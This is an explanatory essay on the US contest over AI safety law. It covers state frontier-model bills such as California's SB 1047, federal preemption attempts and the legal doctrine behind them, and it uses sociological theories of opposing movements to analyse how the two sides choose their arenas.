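# State legislatures, Congress and the White House in the US contest over AI safety law

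## The two sides, the arenas and the law of preemption

Since 2023, Americans who want binding safety rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have argued with people who think such rules would slow a valuable technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey for members of Congress, found no federal statute with broad authority over AI, and Congress has not passed one since. The dispute has therefore moved among state legislatures, Congress, the White House and the federal courts. Each is an arena, or venue, meaning an institution with authority to decide the question. Taking a dispute to another arena in the hope of a better result is called venue shifting. Much of this contest concerns preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

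The Senate made an early start. Center Forward (2026) describes how Majority Leader Chuck Schumer chartered a bipartisan working group in 2023, which held nine forums and in May 2024 published a roadmap of topics for committees to consider. No broad statute came of it, and the main episodes lay elsewhere:

- 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models (the most capable general AI models), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
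- May to July 2025: The House passes a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws, and the Senate strips it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.
- September to December 2025: California enacts SB 53 and New York enacts the RAISE Act, both transparency laws for frontier developers.
- December 2025: President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs federal officials to act against state AI laws.
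- January to May 2026: The Justice Department forms a task force to sue states; it and Elon Musk's company xAI challenge Colorado's AI Act, which the state replaces before any court rules.
- March to December 2026: The White House asks Congress for a national standard, and two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, put forward a preemption bill, the FRONTIER Act.

The arena will change again in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). By late November 2026, a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws had produced an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

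### Who is on each side

Safety advocates want binding rules on frontier models because they expect severe risks from them, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-founded group Encode both sponsored SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works mainly in Washington, argued in its *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) that the risk to important state legislation offset any benefits the 2025 moratorium might bring. Safety advocates also criticize the content of federal proposals. When Obernolte and Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would preempt state laws for three years, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

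Accelerationists oppose AI safety rules because they want AI development to go faster. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is the most prominent of them. It has supplied legal arguments against state AI laws and helped fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that spends on elections.

Both camps are small compared with the alliances they work in. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each federal preemption move since December 2025, though its own concerns are privacy and consumer protection. Child-safety groups matter even more to the vote count. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that Republican preemption proposals have typically included some concession to them. The other camp's allies are the Trump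 administration, large technology companies and some politicians who don't want to accelerate AI. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI Act in 2024 and then, according to Bullock, supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it.

### What each arena can do

A state legislature starts with the widest powers because it can legislate for the health, safety and welfare of residents without a specific grant of authority. Advocates need a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, so a governor can block a bill that both chambers have passed. Once signed, a law stays in force until the legislature changes it, a court strikes it down or Congress displaces it. It can also affect companies far outside the state, since a developer that wants customers in California has to follow California's rules wherever its engineers work.

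Congress can set one rule for the whole country and decide what happens to state rules on the same subject. Doing so requires a majority in the House, in practice 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Supporters of preemption turned to two shortcuts in 2025. The first, budget reconciliation, lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but only if its provisions affect spending or revenue. The second is to attach a proposal to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a 2025 paper from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that opposes preemption, attributes the moratorium's failure partly to how far it had to be reworked to fit reconciliation rules. The paper adds that by November, House Republican leaders were reportedly considering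 the defense bill. A federal statute is also hard to undo, because it outlasts the president who signed it and its opponents need the same majorities to repeal it.

A president can issue an executive order in a day and without a vote, but a later president can revoke it, as Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI. An order also depends on other officials to carry it out. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that Executive Order 14365 gave several agencies a deadline of March 11, 2026, and that only the Justice Department met it. Agencies can make rules with the force of law, usually after public comment, but only within powers that Congress has given them.

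Federal courts decide only cases that someone brings, and the challenger must show a concrete injury and have a legal basis for suing. Justia's *The Operation of the Supremacy Clause* explains that the constitutional clause behind preemption does not itself create a right to sue. Private challengers often rely on the courts' general power to order officials to stop unlawful conduct. An early order can block a state law long before a final judgment. A Supreme Court ruling on preemption can last for decades, but Congress can override it by statute. In 2000, for example, the Court held that federal sanctions on Burma preempted a Massachusetts law against buying from companies that did business there. Congress later allowed state sanctions in some of its sanctions statutes.

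### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", binding on state judges even when state law conflicts with them. The Supreme Court has developed two kinds of preemption from this clause, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains both in detail.

Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that it displaces state law. How much state law it displaces depends on the exact wording. Several federal statutes forbid state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down California's extra rules for slaughterhouses under such a clause, even though the slaughterhouses could have obeyed both sets of rules. The Court has allowed state rules that merely parallel federal ones under similar clauses.

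Preemption is implied when a court infers that federal law displaces state law even though Congress did not say so. Sometimes federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states, as with nuclear safety. More often, the argument is that the state law conflicts with federal law. If a federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, no seller could obey both, and the state law would be preempted. A state law is also preempted if it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, a ground that leaves judges more room to disagree. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, but the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently.

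Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars them from going further. Savings clauses list the kinds of state law that survive, but a court may still find that federal law preempts a claim the clause appears to protect. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the federal car-safety statute had a savings clause for lawsuits under state common law. The Supreme Court relied on it in finding no express preemption, but still held that federal law impliedly preempted a suit over a missing airbag, because regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices.

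Suppose a state requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and Congress then passes a law requiring reports within 30.

| Federal law | What happens to the state's 15-day rule | What a developer covered by the state law must do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, as a floor | It stands, because it is stricter | Report to the state within 15 days and to the federal government within 30 |
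| 30 days, as a ceiling | It falls | Report to the federal government within 30 days |
| None | It stands, unless the Constitution itself forbids it | Report to the state within 15 days |

A federal floor would override a state law that allowed 45 days to report, and it would also apply in states with no rule of their own. A federal ceiling would override a stricter state deadline even if a developer could satisfy both laws by reporting on day 10.

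A fourth case is harder, in which Congress sets a 30-day deadline and doesn't mention state law. A company could comply with both deadlines, so a challenger would have to show that the state's shorter one frustrates a federal purpose. If Congress chose 30 days to give companies time to investigate before reporting, the argument would resemble the one that won in *Geier*. If 30 days was only the longest delay Congress would tolerate, the state would probably keep its rule.

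It can be hard to tell whether a state law meets a federal floor. A 15-day reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 30-day one, but a state might require faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, and then someone has to judge which law protects people more. Some consumer statutes have a federal agency decide, and forbid it to find a more protective state law inconsistent with the federal one. Broadband Breakfast lists the same question among those still open about the floor that Trahan proposed for the FRONTIER Act in November 2026.

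### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order instructs officials of the executive branch. To have legal effect, it must rest either on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). The Supreme Court applied that principle to state law in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the convictions of certain foreign nationals, in line with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum displaced Texas's limits on repeated appeals for review, even though Bush was acting on a treaty commitment. A president who merely prefers lighter AI regulation has a weaker legal basis for overriding state laws, and Executive Order 14365 does not purport to void any.

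Agencies face the same limit. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that a federal agency "literally has no power to act", let alone preempt state law, until Congress confers that power. Once Congress has done so, a valid agency rule can preempt state law as fully as a statute can, which the Heritage Foundation's *Supremacy Clause* treats as settled in modern law. The choice of airbags in *Geier* came from such a rule, a Department of Transportation standard. A policy statement generally does not preempt state law by itself.

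A court can also stop a state law without making a new national rule for AI. The judge finds that the Constitution or an existing federal law already invalidates the state law, and bars officials from enforcing it.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

Opponents of state AI laws have a second constitutional argument, based on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts read into that grant an unwritten limit on the states that applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

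States may not favor their own businesses over outsiders. A law that burdened out-of-state AI developers and exempted local ones would very likely fail. Laws that treat everyone alike are harder cases. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may strike down such a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The law in *Pike* would have required a grower to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, chiefly to benefit the state's growers. Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that bills such as New York's RAISE Act fail this test because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer.

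Bullock thinks the argument will probably lose. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California animal-welfare law despite its large effects on pork producers elsewhere, and the majority was wary of having judges weigh costs and benefits that voters and legislators had already weighed. Whether the RAISE Act improves safety is a policy judgment of that kind. Bullock's reading carries some extra weight because he is not an advocate of state AI laws in general (he calls Colorado's "pretty bad").

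*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reaches a similar result by looking at how technology has changed. In the 1990s a federal court struck down a New York internet law partly because websites could not tell where their readers were. Companies now can, so they can follow different rules in different states. This argument works well for a law about what a chatbot shows users in Colorado, but less well for frontier safety laws, because a company trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily keep a separate safety protocol for New York. *Ross* is a better defense of those laws, because the law in that case survived even though the pork market was also hard to divide by state.

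### Federal money as a lever

The federal government can also press states without displacing their laws, by attaching conditions to grants. Both the 2025 moratorium and Executive Order 14365 did this with the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. The order targets the program's "non-deployment" money, which states planned to spend on things other than building networks and which Bullock estimates at $21 billion or more. Grant conditions need authorization from Congress, a connection to the program's purpose and wording clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting. An AI condition that the president alone adds to broadband money is open to legal challenge on at least the first two grounds. A state might still drop an AI bill to avoid years of delay in court, and the pressure is greater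 on small rural states, which need the broadband money far more than California or New York does.

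## What theories of opposing movements predict about arenas

Sociologists have studied how organized opponents choose where to fight, mostly in disputes over abortion, gay rights and guns. The best-known account is David S. Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's 1996 article "Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity". Earlier research focused on how movements challenge governments, but Meyer and Staggenborg set out to explain how opposing movements affect each other, including when a rival appears and why some conflicts last for decades. They drew propositions from existing research, using the American abortion conflict as their leading example. They did not test the propositions statistically, so a single well-documented dispute can still be evidence for or against them.

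A countermovement is a movement that forms to oppose another's aims and reacts to its actions. Meyer and Staggenborg define it as a network of people and organizations that shares many of its rival's concerns and competes with it for policy, press coverage and public attention. It doesn't need marches or a mass membership. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) applies that definition to the loose alliance of groups resisting climate policy. It also cites Richard Gale's older observation that countermovements typically represent economic interests that the original movement threatens. By these standards, a venture capital firm, the political committees it funds and other groups that favor faster AI development could together form a countermovement. A company that lobbies against one expensive bill and then stops lobbying probably does not belong to it.

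### When a rival appears and how long the conflict lasts

Meyer and Staggenborg give three conditions for a countermovement to emerge: the original movement shows signs of success, its success threatens some group's interests, and that group can find powerful allies. *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of thirty years of this research, adds that movements threatening something broad, such as prosperity or freedom, provoke more opposition than a campaign to protect one stretch of forest. Opponents must also think they have a chance of winning. The tobacco industry tried to build a movement against smoking restrictions in public places, but many smokers supported the restrictions, and public resistance stayed weak and scattered despite the industry's money.

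The article centers on the political opportunity structure, sociologists' term for the features of a political system, such as courts, parties and election rules, that make it easier or harder for a movement to organize and win. Meyer and Staggenborg added the rival movement to these features because each side's actions change what the other can achieve.

When government authority is divided, both sides have more places to act. Meyer and Staggenborg therefore expected conflicts between movements to arise and last more often in federal countries, such as the United States, Canada and Germany, than in unitary ones such as France. The evidence is mixed. *Divergent Successes* (Kimport 2016) reports the sociologist Drew Halfmann's argument that abortion stays contested in the United States partly because both sides can turn to legislatures, courts and the executive. But Halfmann found the issue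 far less contested in Canada, which is also federal. Samuel Peleg, whose work Vidomus reviews, found a durable conflict between settlers and peace activists in Israel, a unitary state, and concluded that deep divisions in a society matter more than divisions in its government. Federalism probably helps prolong a dispute people already care about, without being enough to start one.

In *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, Staggenborg (2024) describes the conflict that did most to shape the theory. After the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, opponents immediately sought a constitutional amendment in Congress to ban it. When that failed, they worked in state legislatures and courts, and blockaded clinics. Their attacks gave abortion-rights groups a reason to stay organized after a victory that might otherwise have led their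 members to stop participating. When the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, the loss energized supporters of abortion rights, as the 1973 ruling had energized opponents. Voters in conservative Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution, and in 2023 abortion-rights groups in Ohio won a ballot measure that added such protections to their state's constitution.

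### Three predictions

Three predictions from this research bear on the contest over AI law:

- The following prediction: when one side enters an arena where its rival can oppose it, the rival must contest it there.
- The blocked-arena prediction: a side that suffers a defeat or cannot make progress in one arena looks for another.
- The partial-success prediction: conflict between opposing movements grows when government gives challengers access but does not satisfy them.

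The theory is better read as predicting that a side will follow its rival into an arena that could decide the outcome. To say that it must follow is too strong, because the link between rivals varies in strength. As Vidomus describes Meyer and Staggenborg's argument, one side's choices sometimes largely determine the other's arena, tactics and demands, and sometimes hardly affect them. The two sides grow most alike when one of them dominates the conflict and a single arena matters much more than the rest. Meyer and Staggenborg later traced both sides' strategies in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics* (2008), using events reported in the *New York Times* from 1959 to 1996. The side that was ahead tended to decide what the fight was about. During long periods without a major victory or shock, each side made its case more independently.

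Researchers also disagree about whether a side that moves to a new arena gives up its old one. Peleg argues that neither side can safely do so, because its rival would then be unopposed there. Vidomus thinks this misreads Meyer and Staggenborg, who meant an arena that a movement has already won, where officials have adopted its goals and further effort would be wasted. In the AI contest, an advocacy group might therefore leave a state capital because it has lost or because it has won, and the only way to tell is by the position of the officials there.

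The blocked-arena prediction should also be read as describing what defeated movements can do, not what they always will do. Dorf and Tarrow (2014), in *Strange Bedfellows*, summarize the 1996 article as showing that movements can change arenas after a defeat because power in the United States is so fragmented. A defeated side may also try several arenas at once, including the one where it lost. Abortion opponents moved to Congress after *Roe*, but they also kept bringing cases to the Supreme Court for almost fifty years, until a Court with new members agreed with them.

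*Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004) traces the partial-success prediction to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. Riots were most likely in cities whose governments were partly open to residents' demands. People in very open cities had easier ways to seek change, while very closed cities repressed or discouraged protest. The same reasoning suggests that a movement with no access may give up and one that gets everything it wants may disband, while a movement with some success still has a grievance and a reason to hope for more.

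*Roe* fits the prediction even though the conflict grew after a sweeping victory, because the victory satisfied only one side. Opponents had lost in the Supreme Court but still had access to Congress and fifty state legislatures. Explaining *Roe* this way makes the prediction harder to test, however, because almost any outcome in American politics leaves someone with access and a grievance. As Staggenborg recounts, both movements eagerly declared themselves the losers when the Court upheld the core of *Roe* in 1992 but allowed more restrictions. They knew that a threat brings in supporters, so a group's own statement that it has lost is poor evidence that it has.

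Meyer found that relatively few studies had tested political opportunity theories against other explanations, with mixed results. Critics complain that researchers can call almost any feature of politics an opportunity once they know how a conflict turned out. Anyone applying the theory to AI should therefore decide beforehand what result would count against it.

### Losing sides and policy images

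Political scientists reached similar conclusions from theories that weren't about movements. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on who gets drawn into it. The side winning a private dispute wants to keep it private, while the losing side wants to bring in bystanders, because a larger crowd may have different sympathies. For example, a tenant who can't persuade a landlord might go to the newspaper or the city council. On this account, changing the arena helps mainly because it changes who takes part.

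Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), arguing that arenas and "policy images" affect each other. A policy image is the common understanding of an issue, including the facts people associate with it and how they feel about them. When most Americans saw civilian nuclear power as cheap energy and scientific progress, a small group of specialists in government and industry could run it with little interference. As more people came to see it as dangerous, opponents found other officials who wanted a say in how it was run, and those officials' attention spread the new image further. Policies controlled by such a group can stay the same for decades and then change quickly.

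In the case of AI, a state seems a natural place to pass a frontier safety bill if legislators think of it as consumer protection, while Congress and the president seem more suitable if they think of it as part of a technological race with China. The theory therefore predicts that advocates who try to move the decision to another arena will often change how they describe the problem too. Meyer and Staggenborg's predictions concern the rival's position and recent defeats more than how advocates describe the problem.

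Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, add that a success in one place can spread. States led on welfare reform, and Mississippi's attorney general promoted the legal theories behind the national tobacco settlement. In both cases, others copied the innovation until it changed policy nationwide. Opponents of state AI laws who expect such copying have reason to treat even one state's bill as a national matter.

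### Other reasons for choosing an arena

Both accounts can make advocates seem more calculating than research on their choice of arenas suggests. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad. She supports Baumgartner and Jones's basic theory, but found that groups choose more experimentally than it implies. They also choose arenas that suit their organizations' needs and identities, and they sometimes move because they have come to understand the problem differently. An AI group could therefore turn to Washington without first losing in a state legislature. Its staff may be former congressional aides who know how to work in Congress, or it may decide that the main danger is weapons proliferation and conclude that only the federal government can handle it.

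*Shopping in the political arena* (Holyoke, Brown and Henig, 2012) surveyed people who lobbied on charter schools at the state and local levels in three states. Some of its findings support the blocked-arena prediction. Advocates who cannot make headway at the state level may persuade local officials to take up an issue those officials had ignored. Advocates also considered whether lawmakers shared their views. But most were drawn to any venue already working on the issue, and limited resources restricted how many venues they could target.

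Because active venues attract both movements, it is hard to test the prediction that one follows the other into an arena. If safety advocates and a venture capital firm both begin lobbying in Albany in the same month, the firm may be following the advocates, or both may have come because New York's legislature had scheduled a hearing. The two explanations would look the same in a lobbying register. Better evidence would be when each group decided to lobby there and what it told its supporters.

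Each arena also requires different resources. A group that is good at organizing volunteers may have no litigators. Halfmann (2023), in *Mechanisms of Coalition Formation*, uses the abortion-rights movement before *Roe* to argue that a group entering a new venue often lacks the resources it needs there and seeks them from another group. Some of the mixed alliances in AI politics could have begun this way, with a safety group supplying technical knowledge and a larger organization supplying members or contacts in a legislature.

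Unequal funding can also make the two sides behave differently. Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, examined gun control and gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015 and found that the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer. Gun rights groups depended much less than gun control groups on events that drew public attention. If accelerationists have richer and more reliable donors than safety advocates, they can afford to follow their rivals into more arenas. A safety group's absence from a minor state capital might then reflect a limited budget rather than a strategic choice.

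### Opponents can act first

Most of this research assumes that a movement demands change, makes progress and then provokes a reaction. Dorf and Tarrow found a case where opponents moved earlier. Until about the mid-1990s, marriage was a low priority for American gay rights organizations, which had other goals and feared overreaching. In 1991 three same-sex couples sued Hawaii for the right to marry, with no campaign by the main organizations behind them. After the state's supreme court took their claim seriously in 1993, social conservatives feared that other states would have to recognize Hawaiian marriages. They pressed for laws against same-sex marriage, and by the end of 1996 Congress and fifteen states had passed them. No state recognized such a marriage until a Massachusetts court ruling in 2003.

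Dorf and Tarrow use the term "anticipatory countermobilization" for organizing against a change before a movement is seriously pursuing it. They argue that new laws against same-sex marriage angered many same-sex couples who had not been politically active, and that these couples then pushed reluctant organizations to fight for marriage. Opponents of change often win early because it is easier to keep a law than to replace one, but their victories can lead more people to organize for the change.

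The evidence for this last step is suggestive. Dorf and Tarrow interviewed ten leaders of the gay rights movement in 2012, all trained as lawyers, and waited for each to offer an explanation before raising their own. All ten said the main reason the movement had not taken up marriage sooner was that the public wasn't ready, and half said the court cases in Hawaii and Vermont were catalysts. So favorable rulings may have done as much as hostile laws to lead the movement to take up marriage. The order of events is much better established than the motives, and it is enough to show that a countermovement can act before its rival wins.

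Dorf and Tarrow define a movement by its wish to change the status quo and a countermovement by its wish to keep it or reverse recent changes. By this definition, safety advocates are the movement because they want rules that mostly did not exist in 2023. Accelerationists are the countermovement, even when they propose a federal statute. The distinction matters less after several rounds of conflict. Vidomus notes that Meyer and Staggenborg preferred the term "opposing movements" for the sides in a long-running conflict.

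### What the AI record should show

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Following | One side starts lobbying, testifying or spending in an arena soon after its rival begins to make progress there | A side leaves an important bill uncontested though it has the means to fight it, or was active there before its rival arrived |
| Blocked-arena | A side turns to a new arena soon after a veto, a lost vote or an adverse ruling, having made little effort there before | A side moves before it has lost anything, or responds to defeat only by trying again in the same place |
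| Partial success | New groups, spending, bills and lawsuits increase after safety advocates win a hearing or a weaker law than they wanted | Activity grows just as fast when officials shut advocates out, or when they give them all they asked for |

Theories of opposing movements predict that each side will follow the other into a new arena. If accelerationists take the dispute to Congress, safety advocates will probably put more effort there, even if they would rather spend it in Sacramento.

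The blocked-arena prediction depends heavily on what counts as a defeat. Before the House passed the moratorium in May 2025, opponents of state AI laws had won in California, where Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and lost in Colorado, where Polis signed a broad AI act. Whether winners or losers appear to have changed arenas therefore depends on which state is considered. It helps to track which laws particular organizations had tried to stop. Fear of future state laws should not count as a defeat, or the prediction could never fail.

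Partial success is the hardest of the three to test. AI companies' revenues, the abilities of their models and public concern about them have all grown since 2023, and any of these could have brought more money and people into politics without a partly successful bill. A rise in activity over three years is therefore weak evidence. The most useful evidence would be a change soon after a particular decision, such as a new group whose donors cite a veto as their reason for funding it.

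### Contesting, appealing and removing

The phrase "changing arenas" can hide important differences in a side's aims. Suppose a state legislature takes up a bill that would make AI developers report serious accidents. An opponent that lobbies legislators to reject it is contesting its rival in the rival's own arena. If the bill passes, the opponent can ask a federal court to strike it down or ask Congress to override it with a different reporting rule. Both are appeals to a higher arena, where someone with more authority decides the same question. The opponent could also ask Congress to forbid states to regulate AI at all, which would remove state legislatures as an arena for AI law.

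Safety advocates' options after a loss depend on where they lose. If they lose a vote in the legislature, they can bring the bill back next year. If a court strikes down their law, they can often write another that avoids the legal defect. If Congress has barred the states from legislating on the subject, even a majority in every state legislature would not help them.

The marriage conflict contains examples of removal. While the Hawaii case was still in the courts, voters amended the state constitution to let the legislature limit marriage to opposite-sex couples, which took the decision away from the state's judges. In 1992, Colorado voters adopted an amendment that canceled some cities' bans on discrimination against gay people and barred local governments from enacting new ones. Removal can fail or be temporary. The US Supreme Court struck down Colorado's amendment in 1996, and Hawaii's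 legislature legalized same-sex marriage in 2013.

Federal preemption can combine an appeal to Congress with removal of the state arena. A federal floor takes the question to Congress but leaves states free to set stricter rules. A federal ceiling with real safety standards also closes the state arena on that subject. A moratorium without federal standards closes the state arena and puts no rule in its place. An executive order that threatens lawsuits or withholds grants is harder to classify, because state legislatures keep their legal powers but risk lawsuits or lost grants if they use them.

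The three predictions cover these moves unevenly. The prediction that a movement will follow its rival into an arena applies to contesting that arena, and the prediction that a side blocked in one arena will turn to another fits an appeal by a side that has lost. Neither explains when a side will try to close its rival's arena. Meyer and Staggenborg's broader point, that each movement alters the other's opportunities, allows for such closures but does not indicate when to expect them. Baumgartner and Jones come closer, because they treat institutions as both results and causes of political conflict and describe institutions competing for control of a policy. But their theory is meant to explain change over decades, and it does not predict which side in a dispute will attack an arena or when.

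The theory could be extended to account for the expense of contesting bills in fifty legislatures. A single vote in Congress could make that unnecessary, so a side should be more inclined to try to remove the states as an arena when its rival can open many arenas at once and when it expects one state to copy another. Companies might want the same federal law simply because uniform rules are cheaper to follow, so an attempt to remove the arena is not by itself evidence of a countermovement.

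Removal should also attract opponents whom an ordinary AI bill would not. Safety advocates would have to go to Congress to protect their access to the states, even with no prospect of passing a federal safety law. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators, including some who dislike their states' AI laws, might join them to defend their own powers.

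## California's SB 1047 and the turn to state legislatures, 2023–2024

### The federal route

The campaign for AI safety rules began with appeals to companies and national governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators that there needed to be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors", according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license the developers of advanced models. Congress did not pass their plan or any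 other binding rule for frontier developers.

A year later, the proposed bills were much milder. In a letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) said that three bills it had endorsed were signs of federal progress. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a new federal body drafting guidance on the risks of advanced models. The others dealt with computing resources for researchers and with AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required developers to test models or withhold dangerous ones.

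On October 30, 2023, President Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute about industrial supply, the order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training very large models. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any developer was then thought to have used. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists what companies had to report: their training and cybersecurity measures, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), and the results of performance tests. A company that found its model dangerous had to tell the government, but the reporting duty did not stop it from releasing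 the model.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, so the reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a 2026 order brought back some similar tasks, but with voluntary oversight of advanced models.

### Why California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, began work on an AI safety bill well before the outcome of the federal effort was clear. He unveiled SB 294, the forerunner of SB 1047, on September 13, 2023, the day Schumer held the first of his Senate forums and almost seven weeks before Biden signed his order. SB 294 was an "intent bill", which states what the legislature hopes to do and cannot become law in that form. Wiener used it to collect comments over the autumn and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

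Senator Scott Wiener's reasons changed over the following year. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, mentioned Congress only in passing, as weighing two proposals. His main argument was that society had let social media spread before anyone evaluated the risks and should not repeat the mistake with AI. By the bill's first hearing, in April 2024, he was telling colleagues that joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt. He told KQED that year that he would love a single federal law but that "Congress has not even come close to passing such a law". By late August he was saying he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted his bill, though he expected "an uphill fight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

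Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means formally backing it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which was mainly worried about a few companies' control of computing power and large models. Encode's Sunny Gandhi gave the fullest argument for not waiting for Congress in *Setting the Record Straight*. He wrote that Congress had gone decades without passing a comprehensive law on data privacy, social media or net neutrality, except for the law aimed at TikTok. He was generalizing from other technologies, and Congress had been considering AI safety for little more than a year.

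California was an attractive place to pass AI safety law, regardless of what Congress did. Wiener counted 35 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called it "a natural place" to start because the technology had taken off there. Democrats held the governorship and more than two-thirds of the seats in both chambers of the legislature, while control of Congress was split between the parties. Wiener had also taken a similar approach with a 2018 law that gave California the country's strongest net neutrality rules.

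SB 1047 would also have applied to companies based outside California, because it defined a developer by the model it trained and did not mention where the training took place. OpenAI warned that companies might leave California, which Wiener called a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024). Gandhi pointed out that a company could avoid the bill only by giving up business in what he called the world's fifth-largest economy.

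As a state senator, Wiener could introduce bills only in Sacramento. The bill's sponsors could have put the same effort into Washington, but in Sacramento they got a willing author with a bill already in progress.

### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. If a company fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million, it became responsible for the result as a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation. In July 2024 no existing model had reached the $100 million mark, according to ABC News' *California considers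 unique safety regulations for AI companies*.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Casualties or damage at the same thresholds also counted if a model caused them while acting with little human oversight and the act would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

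Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down promptly the training, the model and every modified copy under its control;
- write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, then publish a redacted copy and follow it.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough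 capacity to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum was $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for each later one. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

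Under the bill's whistleblower terms, developers could not stop employees, contractors or unpaid safety advisers from reporting a violation to state officials, or punish them for doing so. The terms also protected warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules to apply. Separate provisions created a Board of Frontier Models and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

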